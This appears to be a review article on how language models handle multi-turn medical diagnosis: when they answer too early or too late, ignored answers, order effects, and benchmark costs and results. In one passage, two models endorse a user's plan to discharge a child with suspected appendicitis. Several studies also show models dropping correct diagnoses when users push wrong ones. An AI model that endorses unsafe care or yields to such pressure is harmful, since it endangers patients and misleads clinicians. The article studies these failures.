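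The right time to stop asking also depends on which conditions are on the list. If the chest-pain list leaves out aortic dissection, the evidence will appear to single out pancreatitis sooner than it should.

The sufficiency point comes at turn 21.3 on average, more than four-fifths of the way through the case, and this may be the most important figure for programs that only ask questions. Findings that come so late in a case report are mostly test results. An interview made up only of questions may therefore never reach a sufficiency point, and it should then end with a short list of possible conditions and a recommendation for tests.

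### Answering too early and too late

All nine models often answered at the wrong time, though in different ways. The table gives the share of cases in which each of five models answered before, at or after the sufficiency point, or never answered. The last column gives the share of early answers with extended reasoning.

| Model | Before | At | After | Never | Before, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
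| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 38.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37.4% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 44.3% | 7.9% | 30.9% | not tested |

The smallest model almost always guessed early, and more capable models did so less often. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the Kimi models often made the opposite error instead, reaching the end of about a third of cases without giving a diagnosis. Annotation errors of a turn or two can't explain the pattern. When Feng and colleagues counted any answer within two turns of the annotated point as timely, Qwen3-8B was still early in 96% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 11%.

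Lack of medical knowledge isn't the whole explanation either. Among cases that a model had not already ended, the right diagnosis had an average probability of 70% to 86% at the sufficiency point. The models could usually recognise the answer once they had enough evidence, but many had stopped before then.

With extended reasoning, the rate of early answers rose to between 94.1% and 99.7% across the seven models tested, and accuracy fell sharply in six of them. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 55% to 17%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71% to 29%. In the tests of Bayes' rule described earlier, reasoning made the newer models' updates almost exact, so it seems to help a model weigh the evidence it has but hurt its judgement about whether it has enough.

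Feng and colleagues don't establish why. The instructions may contribute, since they tell the model that the task is "not a real clinical workup" and that it should answer as soon as it can exclude the alternatives with adequate confidence. Reasoning at length about ten named options may also make a model too confident in one of them. The comparison left out the strongest commercial models, so the result may not apply to them.

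The order of the findings and misleading additions also changed the models' answers, a matter for the next section.

### What happens when a program has to wait

To measure how much answering early reduced accuracy, Feng and colleagues reran the cases in which each model had answered before the sufficiency point. This time, the program blocked any answer before that point and gave the model the next finding, as if it had chosen to wait. From that point on, the model could answer or keep waiting. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Between 33% and 51% of the cases went from wrong to right, and 2% to 6% went from right to wrong.

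How much this helps overall depends on how often a model answers early. Qwen3-8B gained 45 points across all 1,050 cases, while Kimi-K2.6 gained 5. No clinic could use this method, because it relies on knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient, but it shows that stopping too early causes errors the same model would otherwise avoid. Among cases in which the model answered exactly one turn too soon, the share with the right diagnosis ranked first was 20 to 33 points higher a turn later.

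A simpler change with a similar effect is to withhold the diagnostic question until the model has all the evidence. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) compares this with asking the question at the start and letting the model answer at any point, with the same case presented in pieces both ways. Accuracy with the question last was about 20 points higher on average than that of the models' first answers with the question first, and close to what they achieved with the whole case at once. A system could imitate this by keeping the request for a diagnosis out of the model's instructions during history-taking.

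In both experiments, waiting brings evidence that the doctors in the original case thought worth collecting, but a program that chooses its own questions may not collect useful evidence. When Kesmen and colleagues made their four open models continue past the point where they had stopped, the lists of diagnoses were no better at the 20-question limit. For patients with one condition, the share of lists that were exactly right fell from 25% after three questions to 15% at the limit. Of the true diagnoses that had appeared on earlier lists, 18% were missing by the time the models stopped. Asking more questions helps only if the questions are good and the program retains what it learns.

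### Checking the evidence before answering

Feng and colleagues then built EVD-Harness, a method that doesn't require knowing the sufficiency point. It lets a model propose a diagnosis but not decide alone whether to submit it.

In this method, a language model first builds a reference collection from published case reports that are not in the test set, recording which diseases doctors found hard to tell apart and which finding separated them. During a case, the program gives the diagnosing model the entries relevant to the current candidates, and the model either waits or proposes a diagnosis. If it proposes one, a second call to the same model, in a fresh context, reviews the proposal. The reviewer must explain which findings favour this diagnosis over its rivals, identify any missing information that could change the choice, and quote the patient's record. The program checks each quotation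 against the record and submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it, reports no important gap and supplies at least one quotation that matches word for word.

Suppose the model proposed pancreatitis after the chest-pain patient said yes to question A. The reviewer could quote the answer about the back, but it should also flag that nothing so far rules out reflux, which is still at 34%. The program would then wait before concluding.

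Accuracy rose for all five models tested. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.6%, and its early answers fell from 50.2% of cases to 14.9%. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 85.3%. On its own, it had rarely answered early but had given no diagnosis in 59.8% of cases.

Checking the evidence may be one of the smaller causes of these gains. In a test on 200 cases, removing the reviewer lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9 points, while removing the reference collection lowered it by 9 to 14.5. Most of Claude Opus 4.8's improvement came from shortening the record of its own earlier decisions to wait and changing how the program handled its replies, which together raised its accuracy on those cases from 37.5% to 75%. A long record of waiting may encourage a model to wait again. Adding the reference collection and reviewer raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy to 86.5%.

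The baseline for one model, Kimi-K2.6, is also uncertain. On its own, it answered early in 49.6% of cases in this comparison but in only 17.0% in the earlier timing experiment. With EVD-Harness its rate was 20.4%, which would be no improvement over the second figure.

The reviewer lowered scores when no more evidence could be gathered. On a set of questions that gave the whole case at once, all five models scored higher when the program skipped the review, with Claude Opus 4.8 reaching 77.6% instead of 69.8%. Requiring complete support for a diagnosis makes sense while more evidence can arrive, but after the last test result someone still has to choose a diagnosis, even if the support is incomplete.

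### When the right answer is missing

MedEVM always includes the right diagnosis among its options, so a model that waits will eventually be able to identify it. This is not guaranteed with patients' complaints. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Stanford researchers Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether five models hold back when they should not answer at all. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3.

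The first test used 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, with the correct option removed from half of them. The models could decline to answer, but on the altered questions they picked a wrong option about 70% of the time. The rates ranged from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82% for Claude Opus 4.7, both on the same collection. Instructing the models to decline unless highly confident lowered the average to about 48%. With that instruction, four of the models lost only about one point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on one collection, but lost more accuracy on the intact questions.

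An exam question with its answer removed is artificial, and a model may assume that one of the options is correct. The second test is closer to a consultation. It used 861 health conversations from a public collection called HealthBench, and language models judged the replies against criteria written by doctors. The tested models gave an inappropriately definite answer in 30% of conversations on average. Instructing them to recommend immediate care for possible emergencies and to admit when information was lacking reduced the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points.

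The average combines two kinds of conversation with very different results. When the patient had left out important details but nothing sounded dangerous, the models answered without asking for more 73% to 96% of the time. When details were missing and the symptoms might be urgent, the models replied inappropriately 5% to 36% of the time. They seem to respond much better to signs of danger than to missing information.

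The measure for low-risk conversations is strict, though, because it counts a direct answer as premature closure if the model didn't first seek clarification. In one example, a patient asked about recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 listed many possible causes and gave some interim advice before recommending a doctor. Many people would find such a reply helpful, but a few questions would have improved it. The main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models under test and had the lowest rate of premature closure in these conversations. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

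### Asking without reaching a diagnosis

A program that never commits to a diagnosis avoids premature closure but is of little use to the patient. In *MedRoundsQA*, fifteen language models interviewed simulated patients based on 1,387 exam and journal cases, for up to 20 turns each. Most models stopped before the limit in most interviews, so endless questioning was not the usual failure. But the models that took the most turns were no more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 18.3 turns on average and was right in 25% of cases, while Kimi-K2.5 used 13.7 and was right in 42%.

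The researchers also varied the maximum length of the interview. Longer interviews made the questions more relevant, but accuracy typically levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. Three resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patients on 60 difficult cases and got 48% right, averaging 7.3 turns. Five of the language models, all from 2024 and 2025, averaged 27% with 12.3 turns. Because the physicians did better with fewer questions, the results suggest that the models' main problem was what they asked and how they used the answers. Current models may compare better with physicians.

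One patient was a confused 63-year-old smoker with a dangerously low blood sodium of 110, caused by a hormone disorder that makes the body retain water. The model had the laboratory results in its notes from the start, but it asked about symptoms and habits for 20 turns, never addressed the sodium, and ended without a diagnosis.

The researchers examined 943 wrong consultations by hand. In 40%, the model hedged between possibilities or gave general advice about tests, even when the interview had produced enough evidence to commit to one diagnosis. In 30%, it never asked the question that the reviewers considered decisive, and 9% ended with no usable diagnosis. A consultation could fall into more than one group. The scoring may exaggerate the hedging problem somewhat, because the automatic judge marked "appendicitis vs. gastroenteritis" as incorrect, and a list of two is the soundest answer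 after some interviews.

### Enough to name a disease and enough to act

The tests above mostly check whether the evidence identifies a disease. The chest-pain patient has a 30% chance of acute coronary syndrome before the program asks its first question, far above the imaginary clinic's 2% threshold for emergency care. But the program may not have enough evidence to name the disease until a hospital has run blood tests and recorded the heart's electrical activity. A program that kept the patient at home until it reached the sufficiency point would have excellent timing by MedEVM's measure, but the patient could die.

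Reassuring the patient takes the most evidence. Lowering the probability of acute coronary syndrome from 30% to 2% would require answers that, taken together, are 21 times as likely without the condition as with it. A no to question C is only 1.8 times as likely without it, so the program would need six independent answers of that strength, which questions alone may not provide.

High confidence in a mild diagnosis doesn't rule out a dangerous one. If a program reached 97% for reflux, the remaining 3% could all belong to acute coronary syndrome, still above the clinic's threshold. MedClarify's gap rule could stop the interview with reflux at 92.5% and acute coronary syndrome at almost 7.5%. A safe stopping rule therefore needs a separate limit for each dangerous condition, and a program should check those limits at every turn before checking whether it can name the disease. Infermedica's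 engine does something similar when it marks answers that suggest an emergency.

A program can also have enough information to name a disease and still give unsafe advice. Handler and colleagues' test of five models included 191 conversations that doctors had written to elicit unsafe answers, and on average the models gave inappropriate guidance in 78% of them. One conversation described a five-year-old with three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, fever, nausea and three examination signs that point to appendicitis. The user asked for notes discharging the child from the emergency department with oral antibiotics and a check the next morning. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, sometimes naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the same discharge notes.

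## Ignored answers and lists that stop moving

Two models endorsed sending home a child with suspected appendicitis, even though the user's notes listed the alarming findings. A program's list of possible conditions can likewise fail to change after one informative answer (an ignored answer) or after several in a row (a stuck list).

### When a list should stay still

A list that doesn't move may still be sound. Some answers are equally likely whatever condition the patient has, so they should change nothing. Others change the probabilities but not the order. Suppose the chest-pain patient answers no to questions A, B and C. With the same made-up figures, reflux rises from 50% to 69%, acute coronary syndrome falls from 30% to 22%, and pancreatitis and pulmonary embolism end at about 5% and 4%. An app that shows only names would list reflux first and acute coronary syndrome second throughout,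 so it would look stuck even though every answer had changed the probabilities.

A yes to question A, by contrast, should raise pancreatitis from 10% to 41% and put it ahead of reflux. If the list stays the same, the program has ignored the answer. A program can also give an answer too little weight. A yes is six times as likely with pancreatitis as with reflux, so the odds of pancreatitis relative to reflux should rise sixfold. If they only double, the program has used less than half of the evidence, and a reviewer who sees pancreatitis rise a little may not notice the error.

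Overconfidence can keep a list from changing much even when the program counts each answer correctly. Suppose the program has already reached 99% for reflux, with 0.6% for acute coronary syndrome and 0.2% for each of the other two conditions. A yes to question A would raise pancreatitis only to 1.2%. This update is correct, because the odds of pancreatitis relative to reflux still rise sixfold, from 1:495 to about 1:83. The program's mistake was becoming too sure of reflux in earlier turns.

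### Answers that go wrong on the way in

A program has to turn the patient's words into a finding before it can use them, and if it records the wrong finding, the list can change without reflecting what the patient said. For example, if a patient says, "It doesn't go through to my back," the program might pick out "back" and record that the pain does spread there. The probability of pancreatitis then rises to 41%, when the patient's actual answer should have lowered it to 5%.

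Vague replies are harder to record. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that scored 68.6% on uncertain replies, compared with 97.0% on off-topic ones. One question was whether a cramp had started during sleep. The simulated patient didn't know when it started but had woken up with it. The system recorded a yes, which the researchers marked as an error. But yes seems a reasonable guess, since a cramp present on waking probably began during sleep. Another supposedly uncertain reply, about whether a baby's feeding schedule was rigid, began "I wouldn't say it's rigid", which most people would take as a no. So some of the errors came from simulated patients giving replies that weren't very uncertain.

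Programs can also fail to record a "not sure" reply. MedClarify removes such replies before they reach the written case. The list then stays the same, as it should, but the program may ask the question again because the written case doesn't include it. Other systems record the reply as a "no".

Two other simulated patients handle gaps in the case file in opposite ways. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, instructs its simulated patient not to treat "not recorded" as absent, and to admit not knowing where a real person might not know. *DDO* (2025), a consultation system, uses the true diagnosis to fill the gaps, so its simulated patient reports an unmentioned symptom if it is typical of the disease and denies it if it is uncommon. These invented answers tend to point towards the right diagnosis, so a good score with this patient is weak evidence of how well a program copes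 with real uncertainty.

### Accuracy lost over many turns

A program may record an answer correctly and still use it less as the conversation grows. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this outside medicine by splitting ordinary tasks, such as programming problems and maths puzzles, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One puzzle about making snowballs became five messages, with the rate of melting in the last. Fifteen models averaged 90% when they received everything at once and 65% over several turns, though the abstract gives the average drop as 39%. The models' best runs were only slightly worse over several turns, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew much larger, so one good interview is weak evidence that a program is reliable.

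The models often guessed at missing details, offered a solution too soon, and then relied on it. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but *TurnFlow* (November 2026) found a similar effect. When its researchers put all the facts into one message, a substantial share of the tasks that models had consistently failed over several turns became solvable. Tasks that the models had consistently passed were largely unaffected.

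One cause may be the program's own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that accuracy on multi-turn maths problems partly recovered when the researchers deleted the model's past responses. Otherwise, a detail the model invented in one turn could carry through several more. If a diagnostic program writes "this sounds like reflux" at turn 2, it rereads that sentence at every later turn, alongside the patient's answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead blame misunderstanding between user and model. Adding a component that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions reduced the loss in performance. Their explanation fits the cramp reply better than it fits a plain yes or no.

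In medicine, programs also lose accuracy because of questions they never ask. Models in *MedRoundsQA* were about half as accurate when they interviewed the patient as when they received the whole record, a drop of 13 to 39 points. They collected only 10% to 37% of the structured information in the record, so forgetting answers can't account for most of the drop.

### Early answers, lures and corrections

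Researchers have to give every model the same facts to separate forgetting from poor questioning. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* does this with MINT, a set of 1,035 written cases from five collections. The researchers cut each case into pieces, labelled each piece with one of 13 categories, such as medical history or laboratory results, and gave 11 models the pieces in turn. Joining the pieces back into one message changed accuracy by less than a point on average compared with the original cases, so cutting them up lost little information.

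When the diagnostic question came last, accuracy was nearly as high as when the whole case was given at once, and it barely changed with the number of pieces. In one series of tests on the largest collection, accuracy was 96.5% when cases came in four pieces and 95.8% when they came in sixteen. Forgetting therefore seems to matter little in conversations of this length.

Committing to an answer early matters much more. When the question came first, models could wait, answer, or change an earlier answer at any turn, and they were instructed to wait for sufficient information. Even so, more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and options, with no facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

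Many models later corrected a wrong first answer. On the largest collection, GPT-5-mini went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6.2% and 0.6%. The small Qwen2.5-3B went from right to wrong more often (16.0%) than from wrong to right (9.6%). The stronger models' answers were not stuck, but every later piece of information in a MINT case was true, so being ready to change an answer could do little harm.

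The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini on ten-turn cases, moving the laboratory results to different points. The table shows how often the model first answered in the turn when the results arrived.

| Position of the laboratory results | All cases | Diseases that depend on laboratory tests | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 45.5% |
| Turn 5 | 13.9% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Turn 10 | 8.3% | 8.0% | 9.1% |

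The researchers call such results lures. Answering at once is sometimes reasonable because a blood test can settle some diagnoses. Early answers led to more errors in the diseases that depend less on such tests. The figures at turns 5 and 10 are low partly because the model had already answered many cases by then. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 25 and 11 cases, so they are rough.

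### A decisive detail that changes nothing

A model may respond to new facts in general and still miss the one that matters. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases, built from the synthetic DDXPlus patients. The first case in each pair is typical. To make the second, a language model replaced only the findings that separate the diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival became the right answer. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%.

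The main measure is the bias trap rate. Among pairs whose first case the model diagnosed correctly, it is the share in which the model gives the altered case the old diagnosis. In the rest of these pairs, the model switches to either the correct diagnosis or a third, wrong one. The table gives both shares, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | First case right | Of these: switched correctly | Kept the old diagnosis | Moved to a third diagnosis |
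|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |

The two models that scored best on the ordinary cases kept the old diagnosis most often. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models learn typical patterns so well that a subtle contrary finding affects them less. Trap rates were especially high for diseases such as pulmonary embolism, whose symptoms overlap with those of common complaints like flu and anxiety. The rates would probably be lower for current models and ordinary patients, because the study tested 2025 models on cases chosen so that two diagnoses were almost equally probable. The models also read each case from scratch, so the test shows whether a detail affects the diagnosis, but not whether a model would revise a list it had already made.

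GPT-5 overlooked the decisive finding in more than 35% of its errors. In others, it mentioned the finding but reasoned too little about it, or explained it away to keep its first diagnosis. So a written explanation that mentions an answer is weak evidence that the answer affected the ranking. A program could write "pain through to the back, consistent with reflux" and leave its list unchanged. EVD-Harness, described in the previous section, checks that the quotations supporting a diagnosis match the patient's record. This catches invented answers, but a program can quote a real answer that had no influence on its choice. Changing the answer and running the case again, as MedEinst does, tests directly whether the answer affects the ranking.

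### Lists that move for no good reason

A program can also change its list when it should not. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the answers does not affect the probabilities. A yes to question A and a no to question B leave pancreatitis at 39% and reflux at 38%, whichever question is asked first.

Feng and colleagues tested this on MedEVM, in which findings arrive one at a time until the model names a diagnosis. They shuffled the findings that came before the sufficiency point, making up to four new orders per case, and left the rest in place. The final outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model. A change could be a different diagnosis or a diagnosis in only one of the two orders.

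Early stopping explains part of this, because a model that answers at turn 6 has received a different set of six findings in each order. When both orders ran as far as the sufficiency point, the model had received the same facts and gave nearly the same probabilities. But for eight of the nine models, the eventual outcomes still differed in 6% to 21% of these cases, so the models' decisions were less stable than their lists. The ninth model reached that point too rarely to judge.

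Changes with no medical meaning also affected the results. The researchers made two versions of a case by adding, at the same point, either a repeat of an earlier finding or a sentence such as "The weather is sunny today." The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Reassigning the letters A to J among the same ten diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes.

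The researchers then added a misleading finding to 318 cases, in a strong and a weak version that favoured the same wrong diagnosis. In the case of the fungus ball in the middle ear, they added a pressure test that suggested fluid behind the eardrum. Accuracy was up to 26.7 points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. This figure doesn't measure the loss compared with a case that has no misleading finding.

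Some of this movement was justified. If a new finding favours fluid, fluid should go up the list until better evidence arrives. The fault is that the effect persisted after better evidence arrived. At the end of the case, the wrong diagnosis was still 4.4 to 12.5 points more probable with the strong version than with the weak one. Even when the researchers planted the finding after the sufficiency point, the right diagnosis finished first less often with the strong version, by 3.9 to 17.9 points.

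### Abandoning a correct early assessment

Patients also suggest diagnoses, sometimes without giving any evidence. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, turned medical exam questions and published case challenges into conversations. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. At each later turn, the user proposed another wrong answer and asked whether the model would keep its answer or switch. The researchers counted a case as correct only if the model chose the right answer and kept it to the end.

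Across 17 models, average accuracy on one exam collection was 57.4% when the options came all at once and 41.0% when they came one after another. GPT-5.2 barely changed, from 90.5% to 89.8%. GPT-4o fell from 69.2% to 52.5% on the published case challenges. Qwen3-32B fell the most, from 70.2% to 5.9% on the exam questions. A coin toss at each of the four turns would give about the same final score (6.3%), so this looks more like a model answering at random, perhaps because of the set-up, than one that gradually gave in.

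Sometimes the right response is to decline every suggestion. Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer and let the model choose "none of the above", then kept proposing wrong answers. GPT-5.2 declined them all in 69.5% of the exam questions and 49.0% of the case challenges, while GPT-4o did so in 41.0% and 19.2%. They report average falls of 32 to 37 points on this test, but they list the same starting figures for it as for the accuracy test, so the size of the fall is doubtful.

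### MedAction's remedy for stuck lists

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, examined 222 cases worked by MedGemma, a medical language model, and found errors in 155. The model often ordered tests unrelated to the conditions on its list, or lost track of what it had already ordered. It also made two opposite errors, keeping its first diagnosis when results contradicted it and jumping between unrelated diagnoses.

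In one set-up, a model keeps a ranked list of possible conditions and orders tests, and a program returns the results from a published case report. If the report doesn't mention a test, the program returns "unavailable". The model can then get stuck, ordering the same test again or waiting for a result that will never come. It is therefore instructed not to reorder the test and to consider other diagnoses that available tests could confirm or exclude. At every turn, the model receives a full record of tests and results, but its own reasoning from only the last two turns, which should limit the harm from its earlier guesses.

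The advice to try another test is sound, but the advice to change direction is risky. An unavailable test gives no information about the patient, so the probabilities should stay the same. If a hospital's scanner is broken, pulmonary embolism is as likely as it was before, and a program that turns to other conditions because of the broken scanner could miss it. In the simulation, the rule may work partly because a missing test is a hint that the doctors who wrote the report didn't need it for the disease the patient had.

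Hsu and colleagues used this set-up to generate 32,681 training examples from 2,896 case reports. Training on them raised a small model's accuracy on a separate benchmark from 51% to 74%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4. Training only on examples in which every test returned a useful result brought no improvement, and the model easily got stuck when a case left the expected path. Training on cases where some tests return nothing useful therefore seems to help, although the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rule about unavailable tests.

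They also devised a score for whether changes to the list follow from the evidence. For each diagnosis the model adds or removes, the program counts the links in a medical knowledge graph (a network connecting diseases and tests) to the nearest test from the previous turn. A high average count suggests the change had little to do with the test. The formula divides by the number of diagnoses added or removed, so a list that never changes gets no score. The score therefore can't detect an ignored answer, and it also overlooks changes in order or probability.

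### Readier to revise, easier to mislead

Making a program more likely to revise its list may help when the list is stuck, but it can also make the program easier to mislead. Guo and colleagues measured both effects by offering a model either the right diagnosis or a second wrong one after it had correctly rejected a wrong suggestion. On the case challenges, GPT-4o accepted the right diagnosis 94% of the time and the wrong one 53% of the time. Qwen3-32B accepted each 47% of the time, so its changes did not depend on whether the suggestion was right. GPT-5.2 accepted the right diagnosis 93% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. A model can therefore accept more right suggestions without accepting more wrong ones, if it weighs them better.

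ECR-Agent, Chen and colleagues' remedy for fixed ideas, shows a similar but smaller gain. The program labels each finding present, absent or unmentioned, and searches for findings that separate the candidates. Built on Qwen3-32B, it got 69% of the first cases right, up from 40%. Among the pairs whose first case it got right, it kept the old diagnosis in 34%, down from 43%. But correct switches rose only from 29% to 35%, while moves to a third diagnosis rose from 27% to 31%. ECR-Agent also penalises a condition when an expected finding is unmentioned, which in an interview could count against the condition only because nobody had asked about that finding.

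Bayes' rule can help with the conflict, because an answer should change the probabilities less when the program may have misread it. Suppose the program records one answer in ten the wrong way round (another invented figure). A recorded yes to question A should then raise the probability of pancreatitis to 27% instead of 41%. If the program asks again and records a second yes, with an independent chance of misreading it, the probability should reach 39%. Repeating the question is a useful check here, although it added almost nothing in the earlier example, which assumed perfect recording.

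A program can also revise its list freely but wait before committing to a diagnosis. EVD-Harness does this by requiring a review before submission. Across five models, reordering the findings changed 28.5% to 44.5% of diagnoses without the harness and 0.9% to 4.5% with it. The models submitted the planted wrong diagnosis before corrective evidence arrived in 27% to 66% of cases without the harness and 6% to 16% with it. Much of this second improvement comes simply from waiting, but accuracy on the unaltered cases also rose.

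For a dangerous condition such as acute coronary syndrome, a doubtful answer that raises the probability above the imaginary clinic's 2% threshold is reason enough to send the patient in. If the answer lowers the probability below 2%, the program should confirm it before reassuring the patient.

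## What accuracy figures show about the questioning

Developers publish accuracy figures but seldom publish a program's list at every turn, which a reviewer needs to find an ignored answer or a stuck list. A high score suggests that the program questions patients well only if a program that questioned badly would usually have reached the wrong diagnosis. But a program that questions badly can still reach the right diagnosis because it guessed, because the case was so easy that any questions would do, or because the case was in the model's training data.

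### What one right diagnosis is worth

A correct diagnosis is evidence of good questioning only to the extent that good questioning makes a correct one more likely. The made-up chest-pain figures give an idea of how much more likely. Suppose a clinic's patients have the four conditions in the same proportions as the starting list, so that half have reflux. A silent program asks nothing and always answers reflux. An exertion-only program asks only question C. A thorough program asks questions A, B and C, updates the list correctly and names the leading candidate. The table gives the share of patients each program diagnoses correctly.

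| Patient's condition | Silent | Exertion-only | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 100% | 90% | 77% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Pancreatitis | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| All patients | 50% | 60% | 64% |

Suppose a reviewer knows that either the silent or the thorough program handled a patient, and thinks the two equally likely. Learning that the diagnosis was correct raises the probability that the thorough program handled the patient from 50% to only 56%. If the patient had reflux, a correct diagnosis should instead lower that probability from 50% to 43%, because the silent program never misses reflux and the thorough one sometimes does.

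A long run of cases is better evidence, but its strength depends heavily on which program the thorough one is compared with. A score of 64 right out of 100 is about 50 times as likely from the thorough program as from the silent one. It is only 1.4 times as likely from the thorough program as from the exertion-only one, which misses every pulmonary embolism and every case of pancreatitis.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If a test contained equal numbers of the four conditions, the silent program would score 25%, the exertion-only program 35% and the thorough program 59%. Testing on uncommon diseases is therefore a better check on questioning than testing on ordinary waiting-room patients, where a program can do well by naming the most common condition.

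A wrong diagnosis isn't reliable evidence of bad questioning either. The thorough program is wrong for 36% of its patients, even though every update is correct, because three answers aren't enough to identify the condition with certainty.

The effect of memorised cases is harder to show in a table of accuracy figures. A program that recognised a published case from its opening sentence could name the disease at once, so its questions would not affect its answer. The questions might even look unusually good, because the program would go straight to the decisive finding.

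### How SDBench reveals, judges and prices a case

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, scores both the final diagnosis and the cost of gathering evidence. Nori and colleagues built it from 304 consecutive case challenges that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. At each turn it may ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and it can commit only once.

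The Gatekeeper, the language model that holds the case file, follows rules written by doctors. It refuses vague requests, so a program has to order a "complete blood count" rather than just blood work. It withholds scans until the program orders them, and it reveals any single finding that would prove the disease only in response to the exact confirmatory test. A program that receives such a finding must have already considered the disease, or at least a test for it. To that extent, a correct diagnosis is better evidence of good questioning than it would be if the program received the whole file at once.

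The Gatekeeper also answers questions about symptoms in the clinical language of a medical record. A patient might say that the pain is "sort of everywhere", or answer a different question from the one asked. SDBench therefore tests a program's choice of questions, but hardly tests whether it can word them clearly or interpret a muddled reply.

A second language model, o3, judges the final diagnosis on the five-point scale described earlier, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. Microsoft's doctors checked this judge by independently grading 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of the system and 56 from human participants. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the participants'. The doctors and the judge disagreed on five diagnoses, and the judge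 had been too strict on four of them. The accuracy figures are probably fair in this respect. But the judge grades only the diagnosis, so a program is not marked down for reaching the right one through poor questioning.

The cost estimate is the only part of the score that depends on how the program reached its diagnosis. The price of each test comes from one large health system's 2023 list, matched by US billing code. Questions and physical examination together count as a doctor's visit, at a flat $300, and the visit ends when the program orders a test. The number of questions in a visit doesn't change its price, so the estimate adds little for needless questions, though it does penalise needless tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out discomfort, risk to the patient and waiting time.

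### The published results

Microsoft published results in *Science* on 22 October 2026 for MAI-DxO, the five-role panel of simulated doctors described earlier, here running on OpenAI's GPT-5. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the figures from the company's announcement. On the 304 hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for doctors who could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

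The 47-point difference on the hard cases is far too large to be due to chance, but it is weaker evidence that the program asks better questions than doctors do. References alone were associated with a 14-point difference between the two groups of doctors, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing about rare diseases. The doctors were also generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually pass cases like these to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test.

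Whether MAI-DxO's work-ups cost less than doctors' depends on the version of the system. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, states that they cost less. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report, gives figures for two versions. The standard version's work-ups cost an estimated $5,430 per case, compared with $4,725 for doctors with references. A version that tracked its spending and could cancel tests after being shown their prices cost $2,241 per case and was right in 80.9% of cases. This version was about two percentage points less accurate than the standard one but cost well under half as much, so many of the tests the standard version ordered added little to its final diagnoses.

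The 2025 preprint had reported similar accuracy with an older model, o3, and a weaker comparison with doctors.

| System in the 2025 preprint | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with the panel and a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Several o3 panels, with another choosing the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 doctors, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |

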